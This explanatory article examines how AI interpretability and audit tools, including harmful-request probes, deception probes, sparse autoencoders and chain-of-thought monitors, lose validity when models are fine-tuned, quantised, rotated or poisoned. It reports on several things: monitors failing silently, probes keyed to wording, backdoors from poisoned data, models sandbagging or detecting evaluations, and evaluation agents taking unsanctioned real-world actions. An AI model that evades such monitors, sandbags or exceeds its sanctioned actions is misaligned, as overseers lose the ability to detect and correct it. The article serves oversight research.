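# Keeping interpretability and audit tools valid when an AI model drifts or is corrupted

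## What probes, explanations and audits assume about a model

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model arrives at its outputs, usually by examining the numbers the model computes along the way. An AI audit systematically checks a system against its developer's claims about it or the standards it has to meet. Auditors increasingly use interpretability tools for evidence, and some companies run the simplest ones on live traffic to catch misuse.

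Researchers build and test an interpretability or audit tool on one model and one collection of inputs. Developers later retrain deployed models, compress them to save money and replace them with successors. Servers also develop faults, and attackers may alter the model files. A tool that worked on the earlier model can then give wrong readings, and the error may go unnoticed because the model still answers questions as well as before and the tool still produces numbers.

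### What each instrument reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer is a fixed series of arithmetic operations, and training sets the constants in those operations, called weights. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given input. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, the residual stream has 4,096 entries for each token.

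No single entry means much. Most interpretability work assumes instead that properties such as "this request is harmful" correspond to directions in the space of activations. A probe is the most direct use of that idea. A developer collects prompts with the labels "harmful" and "harmless", records the activation $x$ for each, and fits an ordinary linear classifier with a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$:

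$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

A high probe score $s$ counts as evidence of a harmful request. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out that a linear probe responds only to the component of the activation $x$ along the probe's direction $w$. Even a modest movement along $w$ therefore changes the score, but activations can move any distance perpendicular to $w$ without affecting it.

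*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. The simplest version averages the scores of all tokens in a prompt, maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, and triggers a safeguard when that value exceeds a threshold. Other versions take the highest score over short stretches of text, so that a long harmless document does not mask one harmful paragraph. These probes are attractive because the model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe itself.

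A probe covers one property, chosen in advance. A feature dictionary is an attempt to list the properties without choosing them first. Its usual form is the sparse autoencoder, which *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines in two equations:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer list $f$, in which most entries are zero because the function $\sigma$ typically cuts off negative values. The decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list. In the version that *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) uses, training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the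 dictionary. A researcher looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and gives it a label, such as "deception". This method assumes that activations are sparse combinations of some unknown set of vectors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an account of Anthropic's dictionaries for its Claude 3 Sonnet model, states that assumption explicitly. The method also assumes, less obviously, that a label written after looking at one model still describes what the feature responds to.

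Feature-attribution explanations assign each feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. A feature here is a piece of the input, such as a word in a sentence or the income column in a loan application. One way to get the number for a word is to delete it and measure how much the output changes. These explanations are judged by their fidelity, meaning how well they identify what actually drove the output, and even a fluent explanation may have no fidelity.

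The last instrument is the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Reading it requires no access to activations. A reader, often a second language model, searches the text for signs of cheating or harmful intent. The text is good evidence only while it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper with signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, called the method "a new and fragile opportunity". Monitorability, or how well a monitor can identify properties of a model's behaviour from what it can observe, may fall from one model generation to the next.

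### Auditing, monitoring and investigation

In *Loss of Oversight*, a report published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide oversight into three activities: auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in operation, and investigating incidents afterwards. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities, and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. Probes, dictionaries and methods that read a model's reasoning are used in all three activities, but under quite different conditions.

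An audit can use slow tools. It produces a statement about a particular system that other people act on, so Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, wants auditors to make clear which questions they asked, which thresholds they used and where their data fell short. He also distinguishes black-box access, which lets an auditor see only inputs and outputs, from white-box access, which includes the weights. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) argues for white-box access on the grounds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. But if auditors turn to activations because behaviour has become unreliable evidence, they also lose the easiest way to check their reading of the activations, which is to compare it with behaviour.

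A monitor has to run fast, use little compute and rarely flag harmless traffic, and it has to keep doing so for months. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system, with activation probes at the bottom, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human response. Such systems depend heavily on what the early layers let through. Kramár and colleagues tested a two-stage version in which requests with a probe score below a lower threshold pass, requests above an upper threshold trigger the safeguard, and those in between go to a language model. With under a tenth of requests going to the language model, the pair missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. But if a model update pushed every probe score below the lower threshold, every request would pass without the language model reviewing it.

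In late July 2026, AI agents in one of AISI's own cyber-security evaluations acted on the live internet, in some cases against real people and organisations. AISI reviewed 122 runs and catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Investigators can count actions if the records are adequate, but it is harder to establish whether the model recognised that its targets were real. The institute's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, leaves this uncertain. A probe could help investigators answer the question only if it were valid for the exact model that acted, on the inputs that model had. Taylor, in a summary of the May report, recommends that developers keep logs sufficient to reproduce concerning behaviour. For this purpose, the logs would have to identify the version of the weights as well as the conversation.

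### Updates, thresholds and error rates

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. With a low-rank adapter (LoRA), the developer leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, giving $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. The developer can keep the adapter separate and add it at run time, or merge it into $W$ permanently. Quantisation stores numbers with fewer bits, typically 4 or 8 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. At 4 bits, each weight is rounded to one of only 16 values.

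To see how people grade a monitor, suppose a probe scores ten prompts. The five harmful ones get 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.40. The five harmless ones get 0.60, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The threshold is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. At a threshold of 0.5, it raises alarms on four of the five harmful prompts, a true-positive rate of 80%, and on one of the five harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 20%. This pair of rates is the monitor's operating point. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm but misses a second harmful prompt. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all five harmful prompts but increases the false alarms from one to two.

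AUROC (AUC in many papers) is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The harmful prompt scores higher in 22 of the 25 such pairs here, giving an AUROC of 0.88. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance. Suppose an update to the model halves all ten scores. Their order doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.88, but the highest score is now 0.475 and a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing.

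In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that scores every token processed by Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test conversations, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text. These results are specific to Beam, that threshold and those conversations.

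### Five kinds of change

A deployed system can depart in five ways from the conditions under which someone validated an instrument.

1. The inputs change and the model does not. This is input drift. Kramár and colleagues found that probes they had trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, with the same model underneath.
2. The developer changes the weights on purpose, by fine-tuning or quantisation or by moving to a successor model. The same prompt may then produce a different activation, which is representation drift.
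3. The serving software changes. A new inference engine or a different prompt template can alter the computation although the weights file is identical.
4. Damage or tampering alters the weights or the computation: a faulty memory chip flips a bit, or an intruder edits the file.
5. The instrument changes. Someone moves the threshold, attaches the probe to the wrong layer, or upgrades the language model that reads the chain of thought.

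Corruption means any unintended or unauthorised change to a model's weights or computation, the software that serves it, or the instrument used to examine it. An instrument is stale if it was valid for an earlier model but not for the current one.

These causes can overlap. Quantising the stored weights changes the model, while quantising activations happens in the serving software as the model runs, and many schemes do both. A chain-of-thought reader that is itself a language model can also undergo any of the changes listed. Still, separating the causes helps trace a failure. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, compared adapters that the software added at run time with the same adapters merged into the weights. Probes degraded almost identically in both cases, so the cause was the change in weights, not the way the model was served.

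A fine-tune on corrupted data is harder to place in this division. Suppose an operator orders a fine-tune on 20,000 customer-service conversations, and a supplier has slipped in 200 that teach the model to reveal account details whenever a certain phrase appears. This is an intended update, since the operator ordered the run, approved the data file and signed the resulting weights. It is also tampering, because nobody at the company authorised the hidden trigger, known as a backdoor.

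The five kinds of change can overlap, because they classify a change both by what it touched and by whether the responsible people intended it. A fine-tune on poisoned data is both an update and tampering, and is best filed under both headings because each prompts a check that the other would omit. Someone should test the probes again, because the update may have shifted the directions they rely on, and should also search for the trigger that the tampering introduced. A signature check would pass, because the operator signed the poisoned model. A new test of the probes on ordinary prompts might pass too, because the backdoor does nothing until its trigger phrase appears.

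According to Taylor, isolated backdoors are usually much harder to catch than hidden goals that a model has some awareness of. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* uses feature dictionaries to look for them, which can work only if the backdoor forms a coherent direction in the activations. Detectors of this kind also transfer only between some models. Tsatsos reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) found a direction that exposed deliberately backdoored models, and that it worked across models with the same base model but failed across different base models.

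### Why validity does not carry over by itself

The case for checking instruments after a change can be put as a short argument.

1. Someone validated the instrument on model $M$ with inputs $D$.
2. The model in service is a different one, $M'$, or its inputs come from a different distribution, $D'$.
3. Good performance of the model at its tasks does not fix what the instrument reads.
4. Therefore the earlier validation does not establish that the instrument is valid now, and someone has to measure it again under the new conditions. This is revalidation.

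Anyone with adequate records can check whether the first two premises hold. The argument depends mainly on the third, because operators do test an updated model before release, but mostly to see whether it still performs its task.

The third premise has a simple proof for probes. A probe with $w = (1, 0)$ and no offset gives the activation $x = (3, 1)$ a score of 3. If we rotate the activation by a quarter turn to get $(-1, 3)$, and adjust the next layer's weights to undo the rotation, the model's output doesn't change, but the frozen probe's score becomes $-1$. In general, if $Q$ is a rotation, the frozen probe computes $w \cdot (Qx)$, which equals $(Q^{\top}w) \cdot x$. This is the score that a probe with direction $Q^{\top}w$ would have given before the rotation. For a random rotation in thousands of dimensions, that direction is nearly orthogonal to $w$.

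Engineers routinely apply such rotations. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates a model's activations before quantisation to spread out a few extremely large entries that would otherwise make 4-bit rounding very inaccurate. The model divides each activation by its length between layers, and rotation doesn't change that length, so the rotation can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The rotation alone leaves the output mathematically unchanged, and after rounding, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 99% of its accuracy on standard tasks. *PrismQuant* (2026) still relies on a single rotation of the whole residual stream, folded into the weights. An operator who benchmarked such a model would notice nothing wrong, but every residual-stream probe from the original model would be reading an arbitrary direction.

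Anyone who knows $Q$ can recover the old scores by replacing $w$ with $Qw$. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, generalise this to two models, possibly with different architectures, that give identical outputs on every input. If the activations span the whole space and the output matrix has full rank, the models' final-layer activations differ only by an affine map $g$, an invertible linear transformation plus a shift. A probe $f$ on the first model then has an exact counterpart on the second, $f \circ g^{-1}$. The second model still encodes the property, but applying the original probe to it requires knowing $g$. The theorem covers only the last layer, and many probes read layers in the middle of the network. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) shows that hidden activations can change at every layer while the network computes exactly the same function.

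Rotation does not affect attributions that depend only on inputs and outputs, because these are the same for any two models that compute the same function. But operators never establish that two models compute the same function, only that they score similarly on a benchmark, and two models can reach the same accuracy by relying on different words. Most benchmarks also leave chain of thought unchecked, because they grade only the answer.

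Taken literally, the argument voids a validation when a single weight changes in the eighth decimal place. I think the objection that this is too strict is partly right.

When a model changes and an activation moves by $\Delta x$, a linear probe's score moves by at most $\|w\|\,\|\Delta x\|$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. An operator who runs the same prompts through the original and changed models and finds nearly identical activations therefore has good reason to trust the old probe without collecting new labels, though this check still requires measuring the changed model. A large movement does not prove that the probe has failed, because the movement may be orthogonal to $w$ and leave the score unchanged.

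The argument shows that continued reliance on these instruments lacks a justification. Taylor's summary calls for risk assessments that look ahead, so that safety arguments do not "silently expire", and AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on. Neither point shows that a given instrument has failed. Reuse relies on what Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption, that a successor keeps the old representation closely enough for a fixed classifier to go on working. Only experiments can show when that holds, and their results so far are mixed. Duan found that fine-tuning often made probes stale and quantisation seldom did, though none of the quantisation methods tested rotates the residual stream. *Relative Representations Enable Portable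 White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same split. Tsatsos moved probes for harmful requests from four base models to eight successors without any adjustment. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on the main test set never fell by more than 0.011.

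## When the inputs change and the model does not

An interpretability or audit tool can become invalid even if the model's weights stay the same. A bank may run the same fraud model for a year while its customers move to shopping by phone and fraudsters change their methods. The inputs, $X$, are the recorded details of each transaction, and the outcome to predict, $Y$, is whether the transaction is fraudulent. Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$, the distribution of the inputs, while $P(Y \mid X)$, the chance of each outcome given the inputs, stays the same. For example, customers may make more purchases by phone, each as likely to be fraudulent as before. Concept drift is a change in $P(Y \mid X)$. For example, if fraudsters switch to small payments, a five-dollar purchase becomes more likely to be fraudulent than it used to be.

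Auditors can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, but to confirm concept drift they need the true outcomes, which for fraud may arrive weeks later. Concept drift makes the model's predictions wrong, but an explanation of how the model calculated them can still be correct. Covariate shift threatens the explanation method or the probe itself, because it brings in cases on which nobody has tested them.

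### Stability and fidelity

An explanation is stable if it stays similar from one period to the next. Neither stability nor fidelity guarantees the other.

Suppose a model computes the score $2a + b$, and a customer has $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, for a score of 7. Many attribution methods measure each feature's contribution against a reference input, often the average case. If the average customer is $(0, 0)$, the contributions are 6 from $a$ and 1 from $b$. A year later, the customer base has changed and the average is $(3, 0)$. This customer's $a$ now equals the average, so the contributions are 0 from $a$ and 1 from $b$. The main reason given for the score has switched from $a$ to $b$, although the model, the customer and the score have not changed.

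Both explanations are faithful. The earlier one explains why the score is 7 rather than 0, and the later one why it is 7 rather than 6. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show the same effect for a model that multiplies its two inputs. For the case $(1, 1)$, a standard method splits the credit equally between the inputs when the reference is $(0, 0)$, but gives it all to the second input when the reference is $(1, 0)$. They ask researchers to report the reference along with the attribution. An operator could freeze the reference to keep explanations comparable over time, but would then be comparing today's customers with an outdated average.

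Some monitors use a change in explanations as a warning. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish explanations of new data from explanations of earlier data. If the classifier succeeds, the new inputs are affecting the model differently. This test works without true outcomes, but stable explanations do not guarantee that nothing has gone wrong.

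Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, trained random forests and boosted trees and then distorted the test inputs. They ranked the features with SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added to the reference. On synthetic data, one distortion lowered a random forest's AUROC from 0.947 to 0.846, but its top five features stayed in the same order. A different distortion lowered the boosted trees' AUROC much less, from 0.960 to 0.926, but only two of their top five features stayed on the list. How much the explanations changed was therefore a poor guide to how much performance fell.

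The same team shifted age and race in COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether US defendants will reoffend. The false-positive rate rose from 38% to 70% for the protected group and from 10% to 36% for the privileged group, though accuracy fell by only about four percentage points in each. Age was missing from the top five SHAP features before and after the shift. The rankings may still have been faithful, because they show which features a model relies on and do not measure its error rate for each group.

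Zafar and colleagues propose running several monitors together and calling for an audit when any of them raises an alert. Their system raised an alert in all 22 combinations of data, shift and model, including one in which the AUROC fell only from 0.8700 to 0.8699. The system has not yet been shown to avoid raising alerts when a shift is harmless.

### Explanations of fraud alerts over time

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi measured fidelity directly on a public dataset of card transactions. The detector was an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random values of random features. An unusual transaction ends up alone after few splits, so it gets a high anomaly score. The detector is trained without fraud labels.

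The explanation method follows a transaction down each tree and credits the feature used at each split with the number of training samples before the split divided by the number left after it. A split that narrows 1,000 samples to 10 gives a credit of 100, and one that leaves 900 gives about 1.1. The method then ranks the 376 features by their total credit across all trees. To test a ranking, Ozechi replaced the transaction's top five features with their median values from the training period and measured the relative change in the anomaly score. If those features drove the score, replacing them should change it far more than replacing five random features.

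Ozechi trained the original model on the earliest 60% of the transactions, split the rest chronologically into four windows of 59,054 each, and trained newer models on later data. The last column of the table compares two ways of choosing which five features to replace when scoring with a newer model: the old model's explanation and the newer model's own.

| Window | Features with a significant shift | Score change, original model | Fidelity old explanations kept on a newer model |
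|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7% | 0.0349 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 70.2% | 0.0337 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 0.0327 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 64.9% | 0.0317 | 0.72 |

With the model fixed, fidelity fell by 9% over the four windows. Old explanations were about three quarters as faithful as fresh ones, and the gap did not widen. The features they named still moved the newer models' scores about 14 to 16 times as much as random features did. Ozechi advises regenerating explanations after every model update where people need an accurate account of current decisions.

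The original model also became worse at detecting fraud. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of frauds caught, fell from 0.27 to 0.20, even though two tests had found no concept drift. In the first, a separate fraud classifier trained with labels did not do significantly worse in later windows. In the second, adding the fraud label did not help another classifier tell old transactions from new ones. The study covers one dataset, one family of detectors and one explanation method, so it is unclear how far its findings generalise.

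These findings are compatible. An Isolation Forest flags whatever is unusual, so a change in what is usual can worsen its detection even if fraud looks the same. But the label test was weak. Only 3% to 4% of the transactions in each window were fraudulent, so even a marked change in what fraud looks like could hardly have raised that classifier's accuracy. Ozechi may therefore not have isolated covariate shift as cleanly as the tests suggest. And because detection and fidelity fell together, the study has no case where detection holds up while the explanations become less faithful, which is the failure that would worry an auditor most.

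The 9% decline also doesn't necessarily mean the ranking got worse. The top five features' share of total importance fell from 0.18 to 0.17, so replacing them would change the score slightly less even if the ranking were perfect. The figure of three quarters depends on how the newer models were trained, which the paper describes in two ways. In the methods section, each model is trained on a single window, but in the transfer results, each is trained on all the data up to that window. If the second description is right, the old model's training data made up 86% of the first newer model's data and 60% of the fourth's, and that overlap would help old explanations carry over.

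### Probes that learn the wording

A probe has no reference input, but it depends just as much on the data used to fit it. Fitting it finds a direction that separates two sets of training prompts, and that direction can reflect any difference between the sets.

Suppose one component of the activation, $h$, is 1 when a request is harmful and 0 otherwise, and another, $t$, is 1 when it contains an alarming word such as "kill" and 0 otherwise. If every harmful training prompt has $(h, t) = (1, 1)$ and every harmless one has $(0, 0)$, the probe $s = h + 3t - 2$ separates them perfectly, with scores of 2 and −2. But it wrongly flags "How do I kill a Python process?", which is $(0, 1)$ and scores 1, and it misses a harmful request in mild language, which is $(1, 0)$ and scores −1. The probe $2h - 1$ would classify both correctly, but it separates the training prompts no better than $s$ does, so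 the training labels don't favor it.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in probes trained to detect malicious prompts on seven open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the training datasets but fell sharply on new datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a standard collection, but 5.4% of a set of ordinary instructions. The probe probably relied on grammar, since its harmless training prompts were mostly commands and its harmful ones were questions, and AdvBench consists of commands.

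Further experiments suggest that wording is the cause. A classifier that counted only words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar datasets. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the same harmless requests, the false alarm rate fell to 17% or less. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

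When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the smaller models answered correctly at least 96% of the time. So the probes failed because of what they had learned from a narrow training set, typically one source of harmless prompts and one of harmful ones. Not all probes rely on wording alone. Tsatsos found that probes beat a text-only classifier, though by a margin that varied with the test set.

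Deception probes show the same gap between what the activations contain and what a probe picks up. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-played deception and applied it to sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Its AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on sandbagging examples. Restricting the original probe to a few directions in the activations raised its AUROC to 0.832, but choosing those directions required labelled sandbagging examples. When a language model chose them without such labels, by judging which ones sounded general, the AUROC reached only 0.662. The same method worked much better on a test about reporting insider trading, where it raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881.

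### Breaking the link between label and wording

If a probe exploits a coincidence in its training data, the obvious remedy is to add examples where the coincidence does not hold. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tried this on probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually train these probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chats. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary chats as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, a probe trained this way classed 94.5% of them as tests. A formal tone without the rigid layout had almost no effect. Training on both kinds of prompt in both formats cut the error on the rewritten chats to 7.2%.

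That is a large improvement, but the retrained probe was tested on new prompts from the same four sources it had trained on. It might have learned to recognise those sources, and its performance on a fifth is unknown. Devbunova also used only one model, Llama-3.1-8B.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave lie detectors a harder test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They asked three models to answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and in a role, such as a flat-earther, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as a normal assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, most existing probes seemed to do well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed a role-play instruction, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers put both answers after the same role-play instruction,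 one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328, meaning it usually ranked the lie as more truthful.

Part of the explanation is that probes respond to whether an answer follows instructions, not just whether it is true. In one test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probes scored a correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square brackets. All but one of the existing probes scored 0.39 or lower, and the exception ranked answers backwards on other tests. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes a related failure in which deception probes often fired on sarcasm and on models that were merely reciting or translating a deceptive line.

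von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included questions where the instructions demanded the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on the role-play test with matched instructions and 1.000 on the test with brackets. The perfect score is unsurprising, since they had designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. The role-play result is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. Even so, passing tests for known confusions is no guarantee. On Gemma 4 31B, one older probe was almost perfect on all three of the team's tests for specific confusions, yet scored 0.171 on the role-play test.

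Long prompts can also defeat a probe that averages its scores across tokens, largely because ordinary text dilutes the average. If a request of 100 tokens scores 5 on every token, its average is 5. When the same request sits among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1, the average is almost exactly −1. Kramár and colleagues found that their averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Training a more flexible probe on long prompts cut the misses to 1.3%, but took 22 times the resources. A design that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3% of long attacks after training only on shorter prompts. It was still vulnerable to changes in wording, and missed 42% of short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories.

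## When the weights change: stale probes and their realignment

When a developer fine-tunes or quantises a model, a probe may give a different score to a prompt it used to classify correctly. Suppose a probe $h$ reads the activation $\varphi(x)$ at some layer of a model $M$, and the developer updates $M$ to $M'$, which computes $\varphi'(x)$ at the same layer. The probe has what Duan calls persistence if $h(\varphi'(x))$ separates the same test prompts about as well as $h(\varphi(x))$ did.

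A frozen probe can fail this test for two reasons. $M'$ may no longer encode the property at that layer in a form that a linear classifier can pick out, or it may encode the property as clearly as before but along a different direction. To tell which, a researcher fits a fresh probe to $M'$ with labelled prompts. If the fresh probe works, the signal has moved, and if it fails too, the signal is lost, at least to linear probes at that layer.

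*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes a clear case of a lost signal. Small models learned to tell synthetic stories under an added objective that pulled each activation towards a reconstruction of itself. The reconstructions left out details of the stories, and those details disappeared from the activations. Newly trained probes also lost accuracy, although the models still predicted text as well as before.

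### How much a rotation costs

In a simple model, the activations of harmful and harmless prompts form two round clouds, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, with their centres a distance $D$ apart. The best linear probe points along the line joining the centres, so average harmful and harmless scores differ by $D$. If an update turns that line by an angle $t$, the difference between the frozen probe's average scores falls to $D\cos t$. The scores in each cloud still have a standard deviation of 1, because the clouds are round. A rotation of 30 degrees therefore leaves 0.87 of the separation, 60 degrees leaves half, and 90 degrees leaves none.

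Tsatsos converts separation into AUROC with a standard formula, in which $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a separation of about 2.09. A rotation of 30 degrees reduces the separation to 1.81 and the AUROC to 0.90, and a rotation of 60 degrees reduces the AUROC to 0.77. With round clouds, a rotation of 35 degrees lowers the AUROC by less than 0.05, whatever its starting value.

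Real activations do not form round clouds, so the angle of a rotation is a poor guide on its own to how much it damages a probe. Suppose the centres are 2 apart, and each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them but 5 at right angles to it. Before the update, the AUROC is 0.92. A rotation of 30 degrees in that plane mixes the wider, irrelevant variation into the probe's scores, and the AUROC falls to 0.68. If the clouds were almost flat at right angles to the line, the same rotation would barely change the AUROC, because the spread of the scores would shrink along with the distance between the centres. A probe is most vulnerable when it relies on a direction in which activations vary little and the update tilts it towards one in which they vary a lot.

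### Frozen probes after quantisation and fine-tuning

Duan ran the largest test of probe persistence so far, on two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan fitted four kinds of probe to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and prompts that a model should refuse, as distinct from safe prompts that only sound dangerous. Duan fitted the probes at six layers, on five random subsets of the training prompts, and then froze them.

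The twelve updates were five quantisation methods, three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal data), the same three adapters merged into the weights, and one QLoRA adapter. QLoRA trains an adapter on a model already quantised to 4 bits. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and subset is one cell. Three quantised versions of Gemma did not exist, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned cells.

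| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Cells where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Cells where AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning holds at any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07. Fewer than 7% of quantisation cells showed a drop that large, compared with more than 35% in every fine-tuning family. Duan attributes this to quantisation methods aiming to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from four adapters on each of two models, so the evidence is narrower than the number of cells suggests. The safety adapter result, at least, was not specific to one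 training run, since the median change varied by at most 0.024 when Duan retrained the adapter with different random seeds.

The monitored property mattered almost as much as the update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of the cells for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These percentages include the quantisation cells, which account for only 16 of the 768 drops of that size. After fine-tuning alone, AUROC must therefore have fallen by at least 0.05 in more than four fifths of the personal-data cells, compared with at most 12% of the refusal cells. An operator who fine-tunes a model should expect a personal-data probe to degrade.

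The privacy probes in particular may have degraded partly because one of the three LoRA adapters, in both its separate and its merged form, taught the model to rewrite text without personal data. But training on a probe's subject doesn't always degrade the probe, since safety fine-tuning left the refusal probes fairly stable. Duan also suggests that a narrow property, such as the presence of a phone number, may lie along directions of low variance. The clouds in the worked example show why such a probe would be fragile, but Duan did not measure the variance, so this explanation is still a guess.

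In most cases the signal had moved but was still present. Duan retrained probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and the median retrained probe recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The signal may have weakened in some cells, but a median this high makes it unlikely that fine-tuning generally erased the property.

### Successors on which old probes still worked

Tsatsos found a more reassuring result with updates that seem heavier. DeepSeek made the study's four distilled models by fine-tuning base models on about 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1. The main test used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words. The frozen probes' AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.010 on the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 on the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the changes ranged from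 −0.015 to +0.053.

Distillation rotated the direction between safe and unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees. If the activations within each class had varied equally in every direction, the frozen probe would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available in the new model. It kept 88% to 98%, which suggests that part of the rotation did not affect the probe's ability to separate the classes. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and they rotated by comparable amounts. Distillation therefore seems to rotate directions in these models by about 30 degrees in general.

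Although the frozen probes' AUROC stayed stable, they did slightly worse than fresh probes trained on the successors, by 0.006 to 0.033 on XSTest and by up to 0.06 on OR-Bench. The fresh probes also outperformed the original probes on the base models, by 0.003 to 0.052, because the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts more clearly. This clearer separation raised the frozen probes' AUROC too, which masked their loss from rotation. These results suggest that an auditor can still use an old probe, but it may no longer be the best one available.

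The two studies differ in nearly every respect that could matter.

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Model before the update | Instruction-tuned | Base model |
| Update | Small adapters, quantisation | Distillation, full instruction tuning |
| Property | Four, including personal data | Harmful requests |
| Prompt format | Chat template | Raw text |
| Activation | Final token | Average of the last eight tokens |
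| Layer | Six fixed layers | Best layer on the training prompts |

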